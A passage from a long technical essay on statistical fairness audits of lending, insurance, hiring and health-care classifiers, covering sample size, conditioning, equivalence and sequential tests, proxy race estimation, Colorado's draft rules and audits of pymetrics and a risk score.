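Here p_a and p_b are the approval rates, z_α is 1.96 for a false rejection rate of 5%, and z_β is 0.84 for a power of 80%. The formula gives 7.85 × 0.4975 / 0.0025, or about 1,560 people per group. A slightly different version in *Statistical primer* gives 1,565. Because the formula divides by the square of the gap, halving the gap to 2.5 points requires about four times as many people, 6,270 per group.

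If group b makes up 5% of applicants, a random sample contains 19 members of group a for each member of group b. The auditor divides the first variance term by 19, and the formula then requires about 820 people from group b and 15,550 from group a. The total is about 16,400, compared with 3,120 for equal groups. Extra members of group a hardly help, since even an unlimited number would only reduce the requirement for group b to about 780. The auditor could instead take 1,560 people from each group, but would need a pool of about 31,200 applicants to find that many from group b.

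### Twenty strata

Suppose the auditor divides applicants into 20 equally large income bands and tests each one separately. To keep the chance of falsely rejecting any band's null hypothesis at about 5%, the auditor applies a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by 20. This raises z_α to 3.02, so each band needs about 2,970 people per group, or about 59,500 per group across all bands. If group b is 5% of applicants, the audit needs about 31,100 people from group b and 623,000 applicants altogether.

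A single test that combines the bands can require far fewer people, depending on where the disparity is. The table shows how many people per group are needed for an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point gap somewhere, when the groups are equally large in every band and approval rates are near 50%.

| Where the 5-point gap occurs | 20 separate tests | Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel | Pearson's chi-squared |
|---|---|---|---|
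| All bands, same direction | 10,200 | 1,560 | 4,200 |
| All bands, half in each direction | 10,200 | No number is enough | 4,200 |
| One band only | 59,500 | 630,000 | 84,000 |

The Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test needs no more people than a single comparison if every band has the same gap. But the test depends on the average gap across bands. A 5-point gap in only one of 20 equal-sized bands averages a quarter of a point, and equal gaps in opposite directions average zero. Pearson's test is a reasonable compromise for an auditor who doesn't know the pattern of gaps in advance.

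### What conditioning costs

Adding covariates can make the audit more expensive even without dividing people into bands. To see why, let e and r be a person's group and output residuals from the residual test, and suppose the gap is the same at every value of L. Then

r = gap × e + noise,

where the noise has variance σ². A regression estimates the gap as Σ e r / Σ e², which equals the true gap plus Σ (e × noise) / Σ e². The variance of that last term is σ² Σ e² / (Σ e²)², or σ² / Σ e². Among N people, Σ e² is about N times the average variance of A at a given L, so

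variance of the adjusted gap ≈ σ² / (N × E[Var(A | L)]).

An audit can therefore use only the variation in group membership that remains once L is known. If L explains a share R² of the variation in A, the average remaining variance is Var(A) × (1 − R²). For the same σ² and power, the required sample is 1 / (1 − R²) times as large as without covariates. Statisticians call this multiplier the variance inflation factor. If the covariates explain 90% of the variation in A, the factor is 10, so the audit that needed 3,120 people needs 31,200. Postcode would explain that much if group a made up 97.4% of applicants in half of the postcodes and 2.6% in the other half.

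Conditioning on a good covariate can reduce the number of people an audit needs, because it also reduces σ². In the original loan example, income explains only 9% of the variation in A, which multiplies the required sample by 1.1. But income predicts approval well, so σ² falls from 0.244 to 0.188. With both effects combined, an audit that conditions on income needs about 15% fewer people to detect a gap of a given size than one that doesn't.

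Conditioning on a proxy for A, by contrast, increases the number of people an audit needs. Suppose the lender's approval rates differ by 5 points at every income, that 4 of those points come from its use of postcode, and that postcode explains 90% of the variation in A. Conditioning on postcode hides the 4 points, which is included-variable bias, and leaves a gap of 1 point. Detecting a gap one-fifth the size takes 25 times as many people, and the variance inflation from conditioning on postcode multiplies that by ten, to about 780,000. With only 3,120 people, the test would detect the remaining gap about 5.4% of the time, barely more often than it would report a disparity at a fair lender.

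### Overlap and empty cells

With discrete covariates, poor overlap appears as empty cells, which are combinations of a stratum and a group that contain nobody. Some cells are empty by chance. If a stratum has ten applicants and group b makes up 5% of the population, there is a 60% chance that none of the ten belongs to group b. With 100 applicants the chance drops to 0.6%, so a larger sample solves the problem. Other cells are empty because the group has no such people, for example if nobody in group b earns over $200,000. No sample of real applicants can show how the classifier would treat a member of group b with that income.

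Auditors often deal with poor overlap by trimming, which means leaving out people who have few or no counterparts in the other group. Trimming changes the population that the audit describes. For example, if an auditor drops every income level at which either group makes up less than 10% of applicants, the audit describes only applicants at the remaining income levels.

| | Group a | Group b | After trimming |
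|---|---|---|---|
| Low earners | 50 | 500 | Dropped |
| Middle earners | 450 | 450 | Kept |
| High earners | 500 | 50 | Dropped |

The trimmed audit covers 900 of the 2,000 applicants and less than half of group b. Suppose the lender treats middle earners in both groups alike but approves 15 of group a's 50 low earners (30%) and 50 of group b's 500 (10%). This lender will probably pass the trimmed audit, although half of group b faces a 20-point disadvantage. The data is sufficient to detect this disparity, since a direct comparison of the low earners gives a p-value well below 0.001.

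Trimming doesn't cause false rejections among the people who remain, as long as the trimming rule uses only the covariates and group labels, not the outputs. The auditor should choose the rule in advance and publish the share of each group that it removes. In this example, a passing result applies only to middle earners.

### How the sample grows with the number of strata

Canonne, Kane and colleagues (2018), in *Testing Conditional Independence of Discrete Distributions*, worked out how many people any test needs when there are d strata, two groups and two possible decisions. They ask for a test that gives the right answer at least two-thirds of the time, both when conditional independence holds and when the population is at least a distance ε from every population in which it holds. Up to a constant factor, the smallest sufficient sample is

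max(d^(1/2) / ε², min(d^(7/8) / ε, d^(6/7) / ε^(8/7))).

When there are few strata, the first term is the largest and the required sample grows with the square root of their number, so quadrupling the strata only doubles the sample. Above around ε^(−8/3) strata, growth is nearly proportional, and doubling the strata multiplies the sample by about 1.8. If every stratum has a 5-point gap between two equally large groups, ε is about 0.025 and this threshold is very roughly 20,000 strata.

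The main obstacle with many strata is that most contain too few people. The test that Canonne and colleagues propose needs at least four people in a stratum to estimate without bias how far that stratum departs from independence. If each of 2,000 applicants is equally likely to fall in any of 1,000 strata, only about 143 strata will contain four or more people. Those strata hold about a third of the applicants, and the test does not use the rest.

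The formula leaves out the constant, so it shows how fast the required number of people grows but not what that number is. An auditor must also translate ε into a gap in approval rates, which depends on the size of the groups. An ε of 0.025 corresponds to a 5-point gap between equal groups, but to a gap of about 50 points if one group makes up 5% of every stratum, because changing that small group's approval rate alters few people's decisions.

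Kim and colleagues later proved that permutation tests achieve the same rate with a fixed sample size, whereas the usual chi-squared test can have much less power when there are many strata. For a single continuous covariate with smooth relationships, Neykov and colleagues found a rate of n^(−2/5). At that rate, detecting a departure half as large takes about 5.7 times as many people, whereas a simple comparison of two proportions takes four times as many.

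### Passing an audit

An audit that covers too few people will usually miss a real disparity, so failing to reject the null hypothesis does not show that a classifier is fair. *Toward Sufficient Statistical Power in Algorithmic Bias Assessment* (2025) notes that studies of bias in higher-education software rarely test models on more than 2,000 people, and suggests pooling data from several sites. With 2,000 people in two equal groups and approval rates near 50%, a test has an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 6.3 percentage points between the groups. If one group makes up 5% of the sample, the gap must be 14.4 points for the test to have the same chance of detecting it.

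With a million people per group, the test has an 80% chance of flagging a gap of 0.2 points, which few people would consider worth correcting. Of two firms with the same gap, the one with more data is therefore more likely to fail.

Reporting a confidence interval helps with both problems. A 95% confidence interval contains every gap that a test at the 5% level would not reject. If the auditor with 1,560 people per group observes approval rates of 50% and 45%, the interval runs from 1.5 to 8.5 points. A reader can see that the lender probably favours group a, but that the disparity could be small or serious.

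To turn the interval into a verdict, someone has to choose a tolerance, δ, for the gap. An equivalence test then reverses the usual null hypothesis by assuming that the gap is at least as large as δ, and the classifier passes only if the data give good evidence against this. At the 5% level, this means the whole 90% confidence interval must lie between −δ and +δ. The three verdicts in Huang and Hooker's audit protocol follow from this rule. An interval inside that range is a pass, one entirely outside it is a fail, and one that crosses an edge provides insufficient information.

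The company Anterior checks its software for approving medical treatments in a similar way. According to *Anterior's Approach to Fairness Evaluation of Automated Prior Authorization System* (2026), it compares a 95% interval for the difference in error rates between groups with a band of ±5 points. That is slightly stricter than using a 90% interval.

Even a perfectly fair classifier needs a large sample to pass an equivalence test. With a tolerance of 5 points and approval rates near 50%, a classifier with no gap needs about 1,710 people per group for an 80% chance of passing. One with a true gap of 2 points needs about 3,430, and one with a gap of 4 points needs about 30,900, although all three are within the tolerance. The planning formula in Huang and Hooker gives only about 1,240 per group when there is no gap. But the formula treats each limit of the tolerance separately, and the confidence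 interval must fall within both, so the actual chance of passing with that sample would be 60%.

Their paper also identifies a problem with the variance in these calculations. A pricing algorithm always quotes the same price for the same customer, so the scatter around a regression line is not the random noise that the ordinary formula assumes. Among 34 Illinois car insurers, the appropriate standard error was between 0.69 and 1.78 times the ordinary one. The required sample grows with the square of the standard error, so an auditor who relied on the ordinary formula could collect less than a third of the data needed.

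Whether an insurer passes can also depend on the tolerances chosen. Huang and Hooker failed all 34 insurers, but only because they required each to satisfy two tolerances, one for the ratio of premiums and one for the difference in dollars. Garrison, for example, quoted premiums about 9% higher in mostly minority areas after adjustment for risk. That was well within the 25% limit for the ratio, but the difference of $34 a year exceeded the dollar limit of $18.51.

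Some tolerance-based tests put the burden of proof on the auditor rather than the firm. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that the gap is within the tolerance, so a small sample favours the firm. In *Tolerance-Based Fairness Auditing*, Tang, Xie and Zhu (2026) base the choice of null hypothesis on the audit's purpose. An auditor who wants to certify a violation should mainly limit false accusations, while one who is screening for early signs of a problem should mainly avoid missing violations. A regulator could screen with a test that puts the burden on the firm, then use one that puts it on the auditor before imposing a penalty.

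In a conditional audit, an equivalence test of the average gap can miss gaps that cancel out across strata. The lender with opposite 20-point gaps among high and low earners would pass easily. The auditor can instead require every stratum to pass. But if a fair classifier has an 80% chance of passing in each of 20 strata, it has only about a 1% chance of passing in all of them. Raising its chance of passing in all 20 to 80% requires about 3,500 people per group in each stratum, or 70,000 per group overall.

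### Small intersectional groups

Audits often need to examine combinations of protected attributes, such as older Black women, and these groups can be very small. A common approach flags any group whose approval rate differs from everyone else's by more than a fixed amount, such as 10 points, whether the group has ten people or 10,000.

In *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness*, Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues (2025) propose choosing the test according to the amount of data. If there are at least 30 approvals and 30 rejections both inside the group and outside it, they use an ordinary test based on the normal distribution. Otherwise they use a Bayesian method. It starts from a flat prior, which treats all approval rates as equally plausible. It then updates the prior with the data and draws many pairs of plausible approval rates, one for the group and one for everyone else. If the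 middle 95% of the differences between the paired rates excludes zero, the method reports a disparity.

The method can report something about a group only if the decisions are extreme enough, and the threshold depends on the classifier's overall rejection rate. If the classifier rejects 30% of people overall, a group of ten needs at least six rejections. At 50%, the same group needs nine. At 90%, even a group with no approvals must have at least 35 members. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (Ferrara, 2026), a doctoral thesis that includes this work, calls the range below such limits the "no-power zone".

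Ferrara and colleagues trained classifiers on 20 random splits each of the COMPAS and Adult datasets. The fixed 10-point threshold flagged some small groups whose intervals for the gap included zero. For one small group in COMPAS, the threshold's result changed in about half of the splits, while the result of their method stayed the same. In Adult, the threshold also missed a clearly supported gap of less than 10 points in a large group. Their method's advantage there is limited, because without a tolerance it will flag trivial gaps in any large enough group.

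The Bayesian method doesn't hold the false alarm rate at exactly 5% in very small groups. If a classifier rejects 30% of everyone, the method reports a disparity in a group of ten when six or more are rejected, or when none are. This happens about 7.6% of the time when the classifier is fair. Testing many groups adds more false alarms. COMPAS has six racial categories, three age bands and two sexes, which makes 36 three-way groups. Testing each at 5% would produce nearly two false alarms on average.

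The method also tests demographic parity, not conditional independence. An auditor could apply it within each stratum of L, but the groups would soon be small enough to fall in the no-power zone. If a lender rejects 70% of applicants, for example, a group needs at least ten members in a stratum, all rejected, for the method to report that the lender disadvantages it. A group of 100 people spread over 20 income bands averages only five per band. The thesis leaves conditioning to a separate method, Condor, so auditing small groups conditionally remains largely unsolved.

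### Monitoring a live system

An auditor may want to check a deployed classifier every month, but repeating an ordinary test as data accumulate raises the false rejection rate. With ten equally spaced checks, each at the 5% level, a fair classifier fails at least one about 19% of the time.

Sequential tests let the auditor check the data as often as they like. In one family of these tests, the auditor starts with an imaginary $1 and in each round bets part of their money on the classifier favouring one group. The rules make each bet fair or unfavourable if the null hypothesis holds, so by Ville's inequality the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. An auditor who reports a disparity only on reaching $20 therefore has a false rejection rate of at most 5%, however long the monitoring lasts.

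For example, the auditor might pair each new low earner from group a with one from group b. The auditor wins the stake if the lender approves only the member of group a, loses it if the lender approves only the member of group b, and otherwise keeps it. At the altered lender, where the approval rates are 30% and 20%, the auditor wins on 24% of pairs and loses on 14%. The best stake is 26% of current wealth, which would typically take the auditor to $20 after about 225 pairs. In practice, the auditor has to learn a good stake from earlier pairs.

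Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing Fairness by Betting*, applied this approach to fairness audits, including those of systems whose model or applicants change over time. But pairing works only if people share the same covariates. He and Sutherland (2026), in *Sequential Kernel-based Conditional Independence Testing via Adaptive Betting*, extend betting to continuous covariates. In each round they compare a new batch of people with all the earlier data, using the statistic behind the kernel test KCI, and bet that the new batch will show the same dependence between group and output as the old data. They limit the possible loss so that wealth cannot become negative, and subtract a small amount from each payoff so that the bets are not favourable under the null hypothesis.

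They tried the method on car insurance premiums in four American states, in batches of 20. To measure false rejections, they clustered areas by risk and shuffled the premiums within each cluster, which removed any link between premiums and minority neighbourhoods among areas of similar risk. Two earlier sequential methods produced false rejections in almost all of these shuffled datasets. A third rarely did but was slow to detect the disparity in the real data. The new method kept false rejections low in all four states, and its power matched or exceeded the others'.

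The 5% guarantee holds exactly only if the auditor knows what payoff to expect under the null hypothesis. In practice the auditor estimates it, and small errors can make every bet slightly favourable. The limit that He and Sutherland prove on the false rejection rate therefore grows with each round. If errors added at most 1% to expected wealth per round, the limit would rise from 5% to about 13.6% after 100 rounds, or 2,000 people. The method also assumes that the data come from an unchanging population, so the auditor has reason to start again if the firm updates its classifier.

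A sequential audit can also use a tolerance. Pitsiorlas, Sourla and Kountouris (2026), in *Sequential Fairness Auditing with Limited Output Access*, set the tolerance at 5 points and drew people one at a time from a fixed pool. After each draw, they compared how well the data fitted a gap above the tolerance and a gap below it, and stopped when one of the two fitted much better. They ran each audit 20 times with a limit of 4,000 people.

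| Data and criterion | True gap | Average number of people | Runs with the correct verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, demographic parity | 17.2 points | 191 | 100% |
| American Community Survey, demographic parity | 9.2 points | 2,349 | 75% |
| Adult, equal opportunity | 7.5 points | 2,751 | 20% |

All the other runs were inconclusive. Audits needed few people to establish a large violation, but they often used up the budget when the gap was close to the tolerance. Equal opportunity was harder to audit partly because it covers only people with the favourable true outcome, which left a pool of 3,362 people in Adult. Audits that condition on several covariates will have even fewer comparable people.

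Pitsiorlas and colleagues also report that a fixed-sample audit of the same 3,362 people was always correct. That audit could not have been wrong, because those people were the whole pool from which the researchers had calculated the true gap. Their stopping rule uses thresholds from a simpler problem and doesn't guarantee particular error rates, so it is better suited to deciding where to investigate further than to proving a violation.

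## What can be done when the protected attribute is not recorded?

An auditor cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, and this information is often missing. American law generally bars lenders from asking about race when people apply for credit cards, car loans or student loans, although it requires them to collect this information from mortgage applicants. Many insurers don't have data on race either, and EU rules restrict the use of data on ethnicity. American regulators have therefore often worked with estimates of race. The CFPB used such estimates in a case over car loans that Ally Bank settled for $98 million (Kallus, Mao and Zhou, *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, 2019).

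### Estimating race from a name and an address

The usual method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines census figures on the racial make-up of each surname with figures on where each racial group lives. For someone with surname s in area g, the probability of belonging to group r is

P(r | s, g) = P(r | s) × P(g | r) / Σ_k [P(k | s) × P(g | k)],

where P(g | r) is the share of all members of group r who live in area g, and the sum covers every group.

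Suppose 60% of people with a certain surname are white and 40% are Black. An area is home to 1 in 100,000 of the country's white people and 4 in 100,000 of its Black people. The probability that a resident with this surname is Black is

0.4 × 4 / (0.4 × 4 + 0.6 × 1) = 1.6 / 2.2 = 73%.

The address raises the estimate from 40% to 73%. Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG) also multiplies each group's term by the share of that group who have the person's first name. If the name is three times as common among white people as among Black people, the probability that the person is Black falls to 1.6 / (1.6 + 0.6 × 3), or 47%.

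Both methods assume that, within a racial group, a person's name is unrelated to where they live. But relatives who share a surname often live near each other, and the category "Asian" includes people of Indian, Chinese and Filipino origin, who have different surnames and live in different places. *ℓBISG* (2026), which presents a new version of BISG, found that for most groups the predictions were less precise in counties where names and places were more closely related. Estimates of party support by race were also less accurate there.

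*How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits* (Xin, Hooker and Huang, 2026) compared BIFSG's predictions with the self-reported race of 1.85 million North Carolina voters. Assigning each voter to their most likely group was correct for 81% of voters overall, but it labelled only 65% of Black voters as Black and labelled 32% of Black voters as white.

### How the estimate distorts a disparity

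Thresholding assigns people to a group when their probability of belonging to it is high enough. *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with the same figures as the lender that approves only applicants in postcode P, where 70% of group a and 30% of group b live. The true gap in approval rates is 40 points. An auditor who estimates group from address alone labels everyone in P as a, including the approved members of b, and everyone elsewhere as b, and so finds a gap of 100 points.

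The alternative is weighting, which counts each resident of P as 0.7 of a member of group a and 0.3 of a member of b. Here it gives the correct 40 points, because the lender treats both groups alike within each postcode. In general, if Z is the information behind the estimate, the error in group a's approval rate is

−E[Cov(1{A = a}, Ŷ | Z)] / P(A = a),

where 1{A = a} is 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else. The error is zero if Ŷ ⊥ A | Z. If the lender favours group a among people with the same Z, weighting understates the gap.

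Chen and colleagues found both errors in about 17 million mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012, using census tract alone to estimate race. Thresholding overstated the gaps between white applicants and Black or Hispanic ones, while weighting understated them. The overstatement depended on the threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% increased the share of applicants left without a label from 6.5% to 63%.

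A small example shows why weighting understates a gap. In one neighbourhood, a lender approves 70% of white applicants and 50% of Black applicants. Half the applicants have a surname that is 80% Black locally, and the other half have one that is 20% Black. The lender therefore approves 54% of people with the first surname and 66% of people with the other. Weighting these rates gives 56.4% for Black applicants and 63.6% for white ones, a gap of 7.2 points instead of 20. If names are related to approval only through race,

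weighted gap = true gap × Var(estimated probability) / Var(A).

The ratio is the share of the variation in race that the estimate explains, here 0.09 / 0.25 = 0.36.

Conditioning on place reduces this ratio, because an address cannot help distinguish people who live in the same area. For example, suppose one of two equally large neighbourhoods is 80% white and the other is 80% Black. In both, 80% of white people and 20% of Black people have one type of surname, and everyone else has the other. The lender's approval rates for each race are the same in both neighbourhoods, and the rate is 10 points higher for white applicants. Without conditioning on neighbourhood, the weighted estimate of the gap is 5.3 points. Within each neighbourhood it is only 2.6 points, and detecting the gap takes nearly four times as many people as it would with recorded race. If the auditor had estimated race from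 addresses alone, everyone in a neighbourhood would have the same estimate, so the gap within it could not be measured.

Another problem is that BISG does not use income, so in an area that is half white and half Black, two people with the same surname get the same probability whatever they earn. If 70% of the area's high earners are white, the estimates for high earners are wrong, which distorts the auditor's comparison of people at that income level. Income is also an incomplete measure of wealth. Among people with equal incomes, those in richer areas may have more savings and get more approvals. An auditor who uses addresses to estimate race will attribute some of that advantage to race.

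Xin and colleagues show how this can exaggerate a gap. They matched the North Carolina voters to car insurance premiums for a standard driver, which varied only by ZIP code, age and sex. The table shows how much more per month Black voters would pay than white voters.

| Controls | Reported race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.66 | $3.42 |
| Age and sex | $2.55 | $3.26 |
| Age, sex, and the ZIP code's income, poverty and unemployment | $1.74 | $2.27 |

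The labelling errors followed the racial composition of ZIP codes. Black voters in mostly white areas, where premiums tended to be lower, were probably more likely to be labelled white. If the errors had instead been unrelated to premiums within each racial group, they would have shrunk the first gap to $1.71, because 22% of the people labelled Black were white and 11% of those labelled white were Black. The controls reduced both gaps, but the estimate still overstated the gap by about 30%.

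A larger sample doesn't correct such errors. In simulations, *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Imputed Demographic Disparity Estimates* (2024) found that uncertainty in the BISG probabilities generally added little to the variance of the estimated disparity. An auditor can therefore get a narrow confidence interval around an inaccurate estimate.

### Correcting the estimate

In the example with two surnames, the auditor can recover the true gap by solving two equations. If k is the approval rate for Black applicants and w the rate for white applicants, then

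0.8k + 0.2w = 54% and 0.2k + 0.8w = 66%,

which gives k = 50% and w = 70%. McCartan, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating Racial Disparities When Race is Not Observed*, extend this idea to large numbers of surnames with a method called BIRDiE. They tested it on party registration in North Carolina, where the share of registered Democrats was 54.6 points higher among Black voters than among white voters. Weighting by BISG gave a gap of 24.1 points, and BIRDiE gave 48.5.

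BIRDiE can also condition on variables whose distribution by race is unknown, which makes it useful for a conditional audit. It assumes that surname is unrelated to the output among people with the same race, location and covariates. This assumption would fail if a recruiter reacted to names. It might also fail for a classifier that never receives names, if Asian applicants of different national origins have different amounts of debt.

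*Principled Frequentist Estimation of Racial Disparity in Credit Approval under Unobserved Race* (2025) estimates race from surnames alone. If it also used addresses, as BISG does, its method would require approval to be unrelated to both surname and address within each racial group, which is implausible for lending. Using only surnames removes the assumption about addresses but makes the estimates less precise, since many surnames are common among both Black and white Americans.

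An auditor who has all of the classifier's inputs could use weighting without any of these corrections. Chen and colleagues note that weighting is unbiased if the model that predicts race uses every input, so the auditor could then average the weighted outputs at each value of L. But fitting that model requires data on race together with debts, credit history and every other input, and lenders rarely have such data.

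### Bounds on the disparity

Without an assumption about names or inputs, the auditor can still calculate the range of gaps that fit the data. Suppose 100 applicants with the same income live in each of two neighbourhoods. Group a makes up 95 of the applicants in the first and 5 in the second. The lender approves 60 people in the first and 40 in the second.

In the first neighbourhood, between 55 and 60 of the approved applicants must belong to group a, because group b has only five members there. In the second, between 0 and 5 of the approved applicants belong to group a. The lender has therefore approved between 55 and 65 of group a's 100 members and between 35 and 45 of group b's, so group a's approval rate is 10 to 30 percentage points higher.

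If the auditor also conditions on neighbourhood, the bounds become almost useless. In the first neighbourhood, the lender may have approved all five members of group b or none of them, so the gap there could be anywhere from −42 to +63 points.

Kallus and colleagues prove that an auditor generally cannot determine the gap from two separate datasets, one with outputs and the other with race, however large they are. In a sample of 14,903 mortgage applications, they compared each racial group with the rest, using county, income or both to predict race. All the bounds on the gap included zero, and adding income to county barely narrowed them. The proxies were more informative in a study of doses for the blood thinner warfarin, where genetic data let the researchers establish that an algorithm was less likely to recommend a high dose to Asian patients who needed one than to other patients who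 did.

Further assumptions can narrow the range. *Estimating and Implementing Conventional Fairness Metrics With Probabilistic Protected Features* (2023) gives conditions under which weighting provides a lower bound on the gap and regressing the output on the estimated probability provides an upper bound. Suppose group b does worse than group a. Weighting understates the gap if members of b do worse than others with the same estimated probability of belonging to b. The regression overstates it if, within each group, people with a higher estimated probability of belonging to b do worse.

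*Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits* (Elzayn, Smith and colleagues, 2024) used bounds to estimate that the US tax authority, which doesn't record race, audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. These bounds were wide but still informative, because even the lower one was a large disparity. Black taxpayers more often claim the earned income tax credit, a benefit for low-paid workers that attracts audits, but this explained little of the disparity. More than three-quarters of it came from higher audit rates for Black claimants than for other claimants, according to the Star Tribune's *Black Americans are much more likely to face tax audits, study finds*.

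Recorded data would be better than any of these methods. Xin and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold people's self-reported race and link it to a firm's decisions without showing it to the firm.

### Colorado's draft test

Colorado has come close to requiring audits that use estimated race. The Colorado General Assembly's *Restrict Insurers' Use Of External Consumer Data* (2021) prohibits insurers from using outside data in ways that unfairly discriminate. The Colorado Division of Insurance's *Concerning Quantitative Testing of External Consumer Data and Information Sources*, a draft regulation from September 2023, set out a test for life insurers that use such data, which include credit scores, purchasing habits and home ownership. The insurer would

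1. use BIFSG to classify each applicant as Hispanic, Black, Asian or Pacific Islander, or white;
2. fit a logistic regression of approval on estimated race, with policy type, face amount (the sum insured), age, gender and tobacco use as the permitted controls;
3. stop if no group's approval rate differs from that of white applicants with p < 0.05;
4. stop if the significant differences are all smaller than five percentage points;
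5. otherwise fit two regressions on all its variables, one with estimated race and one without, and compare the coefficients of each external variable.

If a coefficient changed in the last step, the insurer would have to treat that variable as unfairly discriminatory and correct the problem. A similar test covered premiums.

The five controls are the legitimate covariates L. Errors in the race labels could put an insurer on the wrong side of the five-point threshold in either direction. If the error rates matched those for Black and white voters in North Carolina, and the errors were unrelated to approval, a true gap of 7 points would be measured as 4.6, and testing would end. If the errors instead exaggerated the gap by 30%, as they did for car premiums, a true gap of 4 points would be measured as 5.2.

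The last step has a more basic flaw, which is that it conditions on every input. If the regressions match the insurer's model exactly, no coefficient changes, even when a variable is purely a proxy. In practice the match is never exact, so small changes in the coefficients are almost inevitable. The draft sets no minimum change, so nearly every external variable would fail if the test were applied literally. Regressing deaths, rather than the insurer's decisions, on the variables would be a better test for proxies.

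The American Academy of Actuaries (2023) supported the draft's aim but warned that adding variables to a regression often changes the other coefficients. It also pointed out that BIFSG results depend on which census the insurer uses and on whether it assigns each person a single race or a set of probabilities. The division could prescribe one version to make insurers' methods consistent, but they would then all share its bias.

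The Academy objected to relying on p-values because they depend on sample size. The five-point minimum largely addresses this concern for big insurers, but it doesn't help with small ones, which may have too few applicants for a significant result. An insurer that approves 900 of 1,000 white applicants and 20 of 25 Black applicants has a 10-point gap, but the p-value is about 0.1, so testing would stop. Reporting "insufficient information", based on a tolerance for the gap, would avoid treating this result as a pass.

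The Academy also asked why the controls left out health history, which life insurers have an obvious reason to use. Leaving it out can produce omitted-variable bias. One reply is that the first regression is only a screen, and an insurer that fails it can include health history in the last step. This reply is inadequate because the last step cannot clear a legitimate variable.

Xin and colleagues describe an alternative test that the American Council of Life Insurers proposed in June 2024. It would give insurers more choice over which variables to control for, and it would condition on the outputs of their models. An insurer that always follows its model would therefore pass regardless of how the model treats different groups.

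The amended version of the Colorado Division of Insurance's *Governance and Risk Management Framework Requirements*, in force since October 2025, also covers car and health insurers. It requires insurers that use external data to document the quantitative testing that the division prescribes. But according to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the division had not adopted testing standards when it reissued the bulletin on 10 June 2026. Until it adopts them, insurers may leave the description of testing out of their annual reports.

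## What have conditional audits of real systems found?

Some hiring software passes a bias audit overall while putting a racial group at a severe disadvantage in particular jobs. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern at pymetrics, a company that screened job applicants for employers.

### Hiring games

Applicants played 12 or 16 online games meant to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a classifier to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in a role from those of random people in its database. The company recommended applicants who scored above 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. The researchers obtained nearly 4.2 million applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers, from December 2018 to December 2022.

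Across all positions combined, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The lowest rate is 90% of the highest, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. Researchers at pymetrics had already reached the same conclusion from pooled data.

Bommasani and colleagues then conditioned on position, because the federal guidelines behind the rule apply to each job separately. They counted a position as failing for a racial group if the group's recommendation rate was below 80% of the highest rate for any group and the difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing many positions.

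| | Black applicants | Asian applicants | White applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positions tested | 772 | 883 | 877 |
| Positions that failed | 82 (10.6%) | 47 (5.3%) | 4 (0.5%) |
| Share of the group's applications that went to those positions | 25.9% | 14.7% | 0.8% |

In the failing positions, pymetrics would have had to recommend another 11,513 of the 39,986 applications from Black applicants to match the most-recommended group, an average gap of 29 percentage points. The average gap for Asian applicants was 25 points.

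Conditioning on position exposed a gap here, whereas conditioning on department at Berkeley made one disappear. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, a summary by the researchers, explains this with an imaginary tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, so the two patterns cancel out. In the real data, dilution probably matters more than cancellation, since very few positions put white applicants at a severe disadvantage. Most positions had modest gaps, and averaging them with the severe ones produced a modest figure. Even the average of the ratios within positions was 0.84 for Black applicants, which is above the threshold.

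Conditioning on occupation instead of position would also have missed most of the problem. When the researchers grouped positions by occupation, the average ratio for Black applicants to computing and mathematical jobs was 0.81, although 17% of those positions failed. Only architecture and engineering averaged below 0.8. The choice of grouping matters in New York City, where a 2021 law requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The city's guidance lets a vendor give the auditor data from several employers, and its worked example appears to combine all the data.

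The count of failing positions could be too high or too low. Comparing each group with the best-performing group makes a failure more likely, because one group will always come out ahead by chance. But the same comparison produced failures for white applicants in only four positions, so chance cannot explain the result for Black applicants. The count could be too low because about 60% of applicants had no race on record, which left many positions with too little data. A position of average size would have roughly 86 Black and 342 white applicants of known race. If the true recommendation rates were 46% for Black applicants and 58% for white applicants, right at the four-fifths threshold, the test would miss the difference about half the time, even before the correction for multiple tests.

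The researchers had no measure of how good the applicants were or how well the games predicted performance at work. An employer could therefore argue that the game results are a legitimate covariate. Every position would pass an audit that conditioned on them, because the classifiers used nothing else. But the employer would have to show that the games measure ability to do the job, which Duke Power failed to show for its diploma requirement.

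Stanford HAI also says that the tools "increase racial bias", which goes beyond the evidence. The study did not compare the tools with human screening for the same positions or establish what employers did with the recommendations.

### A health-care score

American health systems use software to choose patients for programmes that offer extra help, such as a dedicated nurse. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, October 2019) examined one widely used system that did not take race as an input. The study covered 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically selected patients for its programme if the system's risk score placed them above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th.

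Without conditioning, the system appeared to favour Black patients slightly. Their average score was at the 52nd percentile, compared with the 50th for white patients. Black patients were 12% of the sample but 18% of those above the 97th percentile.

The researchers then compared patients with the same score, and the verdict depended on which outcome they looked at.

| Patients with the same score | Black patients | White patients |
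|---|---|---|
| Cost of care the next year, at the median score | $5,147 | $4,995 |
| Cost of care the next year, in the top 5% of scores | $35,541 | $34,059 |
| Chronic conditions, at the 97th percentile | 4.8 | 3.8 |

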